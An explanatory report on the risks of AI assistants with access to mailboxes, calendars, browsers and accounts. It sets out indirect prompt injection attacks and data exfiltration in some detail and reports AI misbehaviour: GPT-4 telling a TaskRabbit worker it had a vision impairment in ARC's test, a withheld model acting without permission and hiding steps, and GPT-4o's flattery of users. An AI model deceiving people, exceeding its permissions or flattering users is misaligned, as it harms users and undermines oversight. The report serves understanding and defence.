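# AI assistants connected to personal devices and networks: what can go wrong when they are deployed widely and fast

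## What changes when a chat assistant is connected to devices and accounts

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chat system that a company offers to the public. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft, Claude from Anthropic and Muse from Meta. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the assistant answered questions that users typed, and any further action was up to the user. Since 2023 the companies have linked their assistants to mailboxes, calendars, files, browsers, phones and payment cards.

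A chat assistant can be given access through a connector or a device permission. A connector lets it read from or act in another service, such as a mailbox or a bank account. A device permission, granted by the operating system of a phone or computer, lets it do things like read notifications, capture the screen or control other apps. With either kind of access, the assistant can act on a mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone has a chance to catch it.

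### From text to action

A language model only calculates how likely each possible token (a short word or part of a longer one) is to come next in a sequence of text. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The text and images given to the model on each run are its context. Only the context and what the model learned in training can influence the output.

On its own, a model cannot open a file or send a message. According to an OpenAI text for developers, prompting alone gives access only to what the model learned in training, whereas a model with a computer to work on can run services, request data from other programs and produce spreadsheets or reports. The model does these things through tool calls, which are pieces of its output that other software executes. Developers describe the available tools in the context and train the model so that, when a tool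 would help, it produces a short block of text in a fixed format with the tool's name and the details of the request. An assistant that carries out a task in several steps this way, without a new instruction from the user at each step, is an agent.

The article *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works* describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent software prepares a prompt, and the model responds with either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The same cycle handles household errands, such as "Move my dentist appointment and tell my partner."

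1. The software assembles the context. It combines the provider's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, some stored facts from earlier conversations (the partner's name, say) and the user's sentence.
2. The model produces a tool call that asks for a calendar search for "dentist". The software runs the search through the calendar connector, using the access that the user granted earlier, and adds the result to the context: Tuesday at two, with the name of the practice.
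3. The model runs again on this longer context. The calendar entry contains no contact details, so the next tool call searches the mailbox, and the software copies the matching emails into the context.
4. One of the emails has a link to a booking page. Further tool calls open the page, collect the free times and compare them with the calendar. The text of the page is now in the context too.
5. The next tool call changes the booking. Some products place a confirmation step here, a point at which the agent must stop and get the user's approval before it acts.
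6. A last tool call sends the partner a message. The model then produces an ordinary sentence for the user, and the loop ends.

The user's eight-word request made the model run at least half a dozen times, and longer jobs need far more runs. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the prompt grows as the conversation does. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one run, including its output. When a conversation nears that limit, the software has to shorten or discard older material, and may lose an instruction the user gave at the start.

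A mistake in one step of the loop also affects the steps after it. If the calendar search returns two dental appointments and the model wrongly picks the daughter's, the family ends up with the wrong booking even if every later step runs correctly.

### One stream of text

By the time the agent changes the booking, its context holds text from the provider, the user, the dental practice, the designer of the booking page and anyone else whose email matched the search. All of it reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The software marks where each part begins, and providers train their models to give a user's request more weight than a sentence on a web page, but that weighting is a learned tendency rather than an enforced rule. A language model lacks the separation found in a well-written database application, which sends commands and stored data through separate channels so that a customer's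 surname can never run as a command.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material an assistant will read, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, Shivam's overview for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, lists emails, documents and websites as possible carriers. In the dentist example, the carrier would be an email, which anyone who knows the user's address can send without a password or access to the phone. If the agent's search picks up that email, its text enters the agent's context alongside the real message from the practice. Because the agent can also send messages, the attack may lead to exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who has no right to it.

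### Four questions about any connected assistant

How much can go wrong with a product depends on what the assistant can read and do, who else can give it text, and how many people use the same model.

The range of personal data an assistant can read tends to widen. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes that personal agents work best when users give them broad access to their data, apps and accounts, because this is how agents learn their preferences. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* uses this point as marketing, recommending Gemini to people who already keep their emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards with Google.

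An assistant's ability to read data is separate from its ability to act, and a product can allow either without the other. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, do research in a user's connected apps when they have no assigned task, but in that mode they cannot send messages, change content or control the browser, according to OpenAI's account in The Indian Express. Muse can use a stored login without seeing it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It also matters whether the user can undo an action, because a calendar entry can be restored in seconds but a sent email cannot be recalled.

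Anyone with the user's email address can put text in front of an assistant connected to the mailbox. A browser brings in text from site owners and, on pages with reviews or comments, from visitors. Almost nobody else can add text to a folder of the user's own notes. The danger grows when the assistant has access to both outside text and private data. During OpenAI's developer day in October 2025, as the company presented connectors for agents, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that this sounded to him like a "lethal trifecta" problem, his term for the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. He warned that users who attach private sources need to be very confident that there is no remaining way for the data to be exfiltrated.

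The number of users matters because copies of one model share their weaknesses. A secretary who misunderstands an instruction harms one employer, but planted text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, and a faulty update reaches all users within days. Rare failures also add up. As an illustration, if a billion people (now a realistic number of users) each delegated one task a day and one task in a million went badly wrong, there would be a thousand bad outcomes daily.

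### From plugins to personal agents

OpenAI announced the first ChatGPT plugins, which connected the assistant to other companies' services, in March 2023. Microsoft added Copilot to Windows 11 that September, and in February 2024 Google allowed owners of Android phones to replace the older Google Assistant with Gemini. Connecting a model to a new service still took custom work each time. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for these connections. Shivam notes that developers can now build an integration that works with different models and applications.

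During 2025, assistants began to act without supervision. TechRadar's *Gemini's new Scheduled Actions feature* reports that from June, Gemini could repeat a task at set times, such as summarizing the latest emails. Only subscribers paying at least 20 dollars a month got the feature, and they could have up to ten such tasks at once. In July, Google gave everyone in the United States access to a search function that phones local businesses to ask about prices or free slots. The system introduces itself as an AI, and The Hans India's *Google’s AI Now Makes Calls and Checks Prices for You* adds that businesses can opt out. Agentic browsers, which navigate pages and fill in forms for the user, arrived the same year. The search company Perplexity released Comet in July, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October.

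Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, became popular with programmers. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, whose desktop version can reach local files, browser tabs and other Mac apps. In *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, the newsletter author firesidealpha reports that in OpenAI's own demonstration, ChatGPT Work turned a folder of documents and three open tabs into a slide deck in about 90 seconds.

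AI agents reached the mass market in the autumn with Meta's Muse, which launched on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) calls the launch one of the first times that a major technology company has offered an agent to the general public. Muse takes instructions in its own app or in WhatsApp, keeps working after the user closes the app, and is free for most uses. It runs in Meta's cloud inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the software in it can reach. Ten days after the launch, Muse topped Apple's chart of free apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026).

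OpenAI presented AI agents called Dots on 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), though OpenAI first offered them on its more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a version for billions of people someday (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*).

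By then Google had Gemini Spark, which works in the background across Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Calendar, even when the user's device is off. On 17 November, according to the date in Newsroom America, Google announced a Task mode in the regular Gemini app that can call businesses, go through utility bills and complete purchases. Google had charged for a scheduled email summary seventeen months earlier, but it is releasing Task mode free to hundreds of millions of people in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India.

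Apple has rebuilt Siri so that it can recognise what is on the screen and act across apps. It apparently wants to go further. Pandey (2026), in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*, found job listings in November for an agent that would complete complex tasks. ChatGPT and Claude can now be linked to bank accounts. In early December, OpenAI briefed journalists on the expansion of its personal agents.

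### How many people this concerns

At that briefing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The company had reported 800 million on its developer day page fourteen months earlier (OpenAI, 2025). Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, announced one billion users for the Gemini app with the quarterly results in October (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that OpenAI counts users by the week and its rivals by the month, so these totals are not a sound basis for ranking the products.

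Most of these people use the assistants to chat. Far fewer use agents, and the best figures on how many do come from CNA's *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in enterprise AI push* and from an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower.

| Product | Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | weekly users | December 2026 | ITHome |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | monthly users | August 2026 | TVN24 |
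| Meta AI (Meta's older assistant) | over 1 billion | monthly users | autumn 2025 | TVN24 |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | over 35 million | weekly users | September 2026 | CNA |
| Muse | about 2.8 million | downloads in the first two weeks | September 2026 | The Indian Express |

Codex and ChatGPT Work have about 3 percent as many weekly users as ChatGPT. Google's free Task mode could change the proportion quickly, since people can turn it on with a switch in an app that a billion of them already use, but it's unclear how many will.

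### What users gain

Connected assistants appeal to people because they can handle chores that involve several apps and waiting. Google's announcement gives a first-person account of asking Gemini to get a minivan serviced on a Friday morning. Gemini found the nearest dealerships, called two of them at once, waited on hold and put an appointment in the calendar in under five minutes. With access to the family's utility account and past bills, it traced an unexpected charge of 389 dollars mainly to a heat pump that switched on at about four in the afternoon, when electricity costs most. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer gave a Dot some office work. The Dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped complete an insurance broker's document by finding the lease and researching city websites. Meta promises users a better price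 for their car and lower bills but gives no figures.

These are anecdotes, and the seller picked the first set, but they are believable. Even Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert who trusts none of the commercial agents with his email or bank details, says in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love to have that kind of help.

For many people with disabilities, an agent could do more than save time. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, announced a tool in 2023 that used GPT-4 to describe photographs. A user who wants to book an appointment must still operate the booking page, which may work badly with a screen reader. An agent can make the booking from one spoken sentence. This replaces dozens of taps for somebody with a tremor or paralysis, and the agent can keep track of the appointment for somebody with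 memory problems. The launch texts by Meta and Google do not discuss disabled users, so the size of the benefit can only be inferred, as can one drawback. People who rely on an agent because the screen is hard to use will also find it harder to check on the screen what the agent has done. These users would lose the most if the products were blocked, and careless design might also harm them most.

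### Where the harm comes from

The most obvious source of harm is the model's own error. Models hallucinate, which means they state falsehoods as fact. If a chatbot invents a dentist's opening hours, the user wastes a phone call, but an agent relying on those hours may cancel a real appointment. Google concedes that it has not eliminated all mistakes in Task mode and that some tasks will fail or fall short of what the user wanted. Agents also act beyond what they were told to do. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model more powerful than the one in Dots. TVN24 reports that it had strayed from its instructions too often, did not always disclose its steps, continued without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that was risky. OpenAI caught this before the public had the model, which reflects well on its testing, but the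 case also shows that a more capable model may follow instructions less reliably.

An outside attacker can exploit an assistant's access through indirect prompt injection or more traditional means. Agents log in to other services with stored credentials, and Shivam warns that anyone who obtains these could access the connected apps and the personal information in them.

Users with bad aims can also harm others through an assistant that works exactly as its maker intended. An agent that can phone garages for a minivan owner could make bogus bookings for someone with a grudge against a garage. The victim has agreed to nothing and may not even use an assistant.

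A provider can do harm without any malfunction or malice, through its choices about which permissions are on by default, what data it keeps, when a product is ready and how it earns money. According to Newsroom America, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta plans to finance Muse with a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn more when Muse buys more, whether or not the purchases suit the user. Meta says that conversations with Muse do not go to its advertising systems, but users who don't want their interactions to train its models must opt out, as they must on OpenAI's personal plans. Kovetz thinks that the leading firms rushed their agents to market without sufficient security.

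These sources call for different remedies. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes but is just as useful to a fraudster, and a confirmation step may stop a planted instruction but doesn't change the provider's business model. Several sources can also contribute to the same incident. For example, an attacker sends an email, the model follows the instructions in it instead of treating them as information, and a message with private data goes out because the provider left the permission to send switched on.

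## GPT-4 and the first ChatGPT plugins, 2023

In February and March 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI released a new language model to the public and began connecting it to other companies' services. OpenAI had already documented many of the dangers. Both companies went ahead because they thought limited public use was the best way to find the remaining faults.

### Bing Chat's first weeks

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, at first for a limited number of people. It planned to extend the preview to millions within weeks and expected real-world use to provide "the critical feedback required to improve our models as we scale" (Microsoft, 2023).

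The chatbot soon produced bizarre replies. Willison (2023) recalled in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that his page collecting some of them drew over a million visitors. One reply was "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), researchers and journalists also got the chatbot to sound emotional and reveal internal information.

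Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reported that most of the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. The post gave two explanations: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. Both fit the way a context works, since a quarrel stays in it and influences later replies.

On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five questions per session and 50 per day. Few people would notice the daily limit, since only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* update on the chat function. Within a week the company began raising the limits. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* post on the increase also announced a test of three settings for the chatbot's tone, from precise to creative. By 1 June users could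 ask 30 questions per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft had contained an embarrassing fault in Bing Chat within ten days. The damage stayed small largely because the chatbot could search and talk but had no access to anyone's accounts. Within the first week, some users were asking for it to book flights and send email.

### OpenAI's tests before the release

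OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* reports that Bing's preview users had already been talking to an early version for five weeks. Two days after the release, Morris (2023) found in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* that the wait for Bing had shrunk to almost nothing.

In a system card, a developer describes a model's risks and its own precautions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision. Bing's users therefore had an early version before that work was finished.

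OpenAI examined twelve areas of risk. Seven concern what the model might write or help someone do: hallucinations, harmful content, unequal treatment of social groups, disinformation, weapons, breaches of privacy and cyberattacks. The other five are economic effects, users' overreliance on the model, the acceleration of AI development, interactions with other systems, and risky behaviour that might emerge as models become more capable. In a footnote, OpenAI warns that sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers, can worsen as models grow.

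More than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare, helped test GPT-4 by red-teaming it, which means looking for flaws the way an attacker would. OpenAI acknowledged that many of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms. After safety training, GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI still described its safeguards as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

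One of the outside groups, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources on its own. ARC ran the model in a loop like those of today's agents, so that it could execute code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. However, ARC did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which had a longer context and was better at solving some problems.

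Another tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking what suppliers sold, and the model used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a harmless starting point, but OpenAI noted that the same method could work for dangerous compounds. It concluded that developers should test powerful models together with the tools and organisations around them. It also warned about many institutions relying on one model. For example, if several banks used GPT-4 to think about economic risks, their decisions might become correlated and endanger the whole system.

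OpenAI warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model improves, because users who find it accurate on subjects they know may trust it on subjects they don't. Users of connected assistants are similarly tempted to approve actions without reading them at each confirmation step, because this works well most of the time.

### A forecast of the race

OpenAI also considered whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up its competitors. It feared a race that would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. To study this, the company recruited forecasters with strong competition records and asked how the timing, publicity and commercial form of the release might affect signs of acceleration.

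The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that GPT-4's international impact would most likely come through higher demand for competing products in other countries.

OpenAI went ahead with the release in March, with a teaser video that featured two senior Microsoft executives. The company described its forecasting method as experimental and observed that quiet publicity has a limited effect when the public can easily try a striking new ability. The system card does not estimate how much a delay would have slowed the race, so the forecast is weak evidence that waiting would have made a large difference. It still shows that OpenAI had foreseen the problem and had received advice on how to reduce it.

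### The plugins and their safeguards

Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT. Twelve outside companies had built the first ones, including Expedia for travel, Instacart for groceries and Slack for workplace messages. OpenAI supplied a web browser and a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. It also published software for a retrieval plugin that let ChatGPT search a user's own files, notes and emails. ChatGPT used all of these through tool calls.

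According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the new connections could lead to harmful or unintended actions, help people who wanted to defraud or mislead others, and extend the consequences of the model's mistakes to new domains. Testers inside and outside the company had already found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI responded with several restrictions:

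- It first gave access to a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list, and users chose which plugins to enable.
- The browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms. It showed the sites it had visited and cited its sources.
- The code interpreter ran in a sandbox without internet access.
- For the retrieval plugin, OpenAI told developers to add only material that they had the right to use and share. It considered privacy and authorisation the main risks, because the plugin had no effects outside the conversation.

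These restrictions made sense for each plugin on its own. But when several plugins are enabled, a read-only plugin can bring in an attacker's instructions and another can carry them out. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked leaving humans "out of the loop". He asked what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online or get into a bank account.

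By early June, Willison had seen a first working demonstration of such a combination. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page through one plugin. Text on the page triggered a second plugin, and the attack exfiltrated private email. Plugins were slow to catch on, so many people may never have been exposed to this. Willison used OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter every day but had not found a plugin from another developer that he kept using.

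### Attacks through web pages and emails

Researchers already knew about the technique. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in February, before OpenAI announced GPT-4 or the plugins. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model, not a third party. Greshake and colleagues later extended their experiments to GPT-4.

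The researchers attacked Bing Chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and several mock assistants. They had built the mock assistants on OpenAI's models before comparable products came out, and given them search, email, an address book and a memory. To test Bing Chat, they used a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that lets the chatbot read the page a user has open.

In one such test, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Hidden text on the open page had given Bing Chat the goal of obtaining the user's real name. After answering, the chatbot asked about the user's plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and then asked about pen names. Once it had a name, it urged the user to open a link, which can send information to an attacker. The hidden text had specified the goal but none of these tactics.

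The researchers predicted six kinds of harm and demonstrated examples of each.

| Kind of harm | What the attack achieved | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Drew personal details out of the user and prepared their exfiltration | Bing Chat, mock assistant |
| Fraud | Promised a free gift card to lure the user to a link | Bing Chat |
| Intrusion | Made the assistant fetch new orders from an attacker, or reload planted text from its own memory | mock assistants |
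| Malware | Placed malicious links in answers, or forwarded the planted text to the user's contacts | Bing Chat, mock email assistant |
| Manipulated content | Produced false summaries and hid a newspaper's reporting | Bing Chat |
| Loss of availability | Made the assistant time out or run useless searches | Bing Chat |

Bing Chat's filters blocked certain requests when a user typed them but not when they came from a web page. In most cases, the planted instruction stayed active for the rest of the conversation. The attack on GitHub Copilot was less reliable and lost much of its effect in larger programs.

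These experiments show that the attacks were possible, but give little indication of how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues measured no attack success rate, played the victims themselves and planted nothing on public websites. They had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software. But their planted text often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, so an attacker would have needed little skill.

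The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft, and argued that safeguards were not keeping up with an "AI-integration race". On 1 March, commenting on the attack, Willison said that letting chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble". Two of OpenAI's choices look weaker in light of this work. Limiting the browser to retrieving pages does not stop it from sending data out, because the address it requests may contain the data. A retrieval plugin without outside effects can still bring planted text into the conversation from a document or email.

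### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system in stages, studies how people use it and makes corrections before giving it to more people. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. Real use reveals faults that a developer's tests miss.
2. Faults cost little if they come to light early, while models are weak and users are few.
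3. Release in stages gives society time to adapt before more capable systems arrive.

Microsoft's experience with Bing Chat supports the first premise. After the first week, the company wrote that this kind of development "can't be done solely in the lab". OpenAI could also cite a measured benefit. It trained GPT-4 partly on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on an internal test of avoiding false statements about the world. Some of that gain presumably came from other improvements.

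But a 15-question conversation is not unusual, and a hired tester could have held one. OpenAI's red-teamers and Greshake and colleagues also found the main dangers of connected assistants without a public release. Attacks designed to go unnoticed also weaken this premise, because victims can't report what they don't notice.

Another objection is moral, because the harm can fall on people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Greshake and colleagues mention that ChatGPT falsely said a law professor had been accused of sexual harassment and invented a prison term for an Australian mayor. Connecting an assistant to a mailbox also puts at risk everyone who has written to its owner. OpenAI responded by limiting early access and enforcing its usage policies through automated monitoring and human reviewers. This reduces the number of people affected, but only the users have consented, by joining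 a waiting list.

The second premise holds only if the developer can repair a fault or withdraw the product. Microsoft could shorten everyone's conversations overnight because it ran the chatbot on its own servers. Indirect prompt injection was much harder to fix. Greshake and colleagues found it hard to imagine a foolproof defence and compared the existing approach to whack-a-mole, because developers blocked individual tricks while new ones appeared.

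Companies kept adding connections in the meantime. In May, Microsoft (2023) presented a plan for Bing Chat to carry out actions, and again said that real-world testing had made expansion possible. Integrations become hard to remove once people have built their routines around them. OpenAI warned that users who depend on a model could lose important skills.

OpenAI responded to this worry by starting with tight limits. It accepted that the code interpreter would be less useful without internet access and called this "the right initial tradeoff". This is a reasonable way to limit the harm from early faults, but "initial" implies that the company expected to relax the limits later. The approach protects users only if the company is willing to keep each restriction until the fault behind it is fixed.

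No single company controls the pace that the third premise depends on. OpenAI announced plugins just over six weeks after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which left schools, courts and regulators very little time to adapt. Competition makes this worse, because a company that tests for longer may lose users to one that doesn't. OpenAI's forecasters had predicted that its decisions about timing would affect this competition.

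OpenAI could answer that it had spent six months on safety work. It could also point to its Charter, in which it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But that promise concerns the last stage of a race towards very advanced AI and does not limit competition to sell assistants. A company might also say that if it held back, its rivals would release similar products anyway. This may well be true, but every rival can say the same, so it is a better argument for common rules than for an early release.

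Iterative deployment works best for faults that users notice and the developer can quickly repair, such as Bing Chat's outbursts. Users may not notice planted instructions, and the developer may not be able to fix the problem quickly.

### What has come true since

| Prediction from 2023 | Who made it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text will make assistants give away private data | Greshake and colleagues | True, first in Rehberger's demonstration and later in attacks on Copilot and Gemini |
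| Connections will help people who want to harm others | OpenAI | True, as attackers' use of connected assistants shows |
| Models will take unintended actions | OpenAI | True in testing, where GPT-6.1 Astra continued tasks without asking permission |
| Chatbots may gain access to bank accounts | Hendrycks, in the Financial Times | True as far as access goes, since users can now link ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts |
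| Sycophancy can worsen as models grow | OpenAI | Partly true, since sycophancy became a public problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but one update cannot establish a trend with size |
| A race will speed up releases and lower safety standards | OpenAI | True for speed, with Muse, Dots and Google's Task mode announced within ten weeks in 2026; the effect on standards is harder to establish |

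## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the last week of April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users and encourage some of their worst ideas after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the assistant. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of what went wrong, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, all of whom started with the same default personality. The change therefore reached people in many different situations at once, including some in a mental health crisis.

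### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes how the company updates its models. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

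The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

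### How ratings can reward flattery

A user who asks whether to send an angry letter may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good, but any thumbs-up usually comes in the first minute, when the user knows only how the answer feels. Human raters also tend to like agreement. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported that raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. Reinforcement learning applies such preferences over many examples, so a slight bias in the ratings can become a consistent tendency in the model.

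Changing the weights of the training signals can make a model more flattering even if nobody at the company wants that. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal counts for 80 percent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, and training discourages it. If the primary signal counts for only 60 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training encourages it.

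### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI ran the update through its usual checks. The results of automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, so they were poorly suited to detecting a fault that harms the user.

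Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but it was not on the testers' list of things to check, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

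The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If those ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will also do well in the test.

### Four days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Over the weekend, users posted examples online, including a reply that congratulated someone on stopping psychiatric medication. By Sunday the company had also recognised the fault. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

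Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the affair, called the explanation in the first account "paper thin". In the second, much more specific account, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, to announce even subtle updates and to consider trials with volunteers.

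Users caught this fault quickly because the flattery was blatant. A slower change took much longer to become a public issue. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The researchers' monitoring method could have detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024, half a year before the faulty update. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population, and people choose what to post, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such attachment was. But it suggests that the version OpenAI restored in April already had effects that deserved attention.

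### What sycophancy does to users

In the most prominent experiments, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other forum members had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

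In one of three experiments on people, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others to a version that disapproved. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to want to use it again. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from being criticised.

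In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks and compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Participants who had a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day. At the end, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people, but came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. These effects are small, but the chatbots in the study could not remember earlier conversations, whereas ChatGPT can.

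The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning. Even so, it made people's choices less extreme. The gap between participants who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected the gap to widen.

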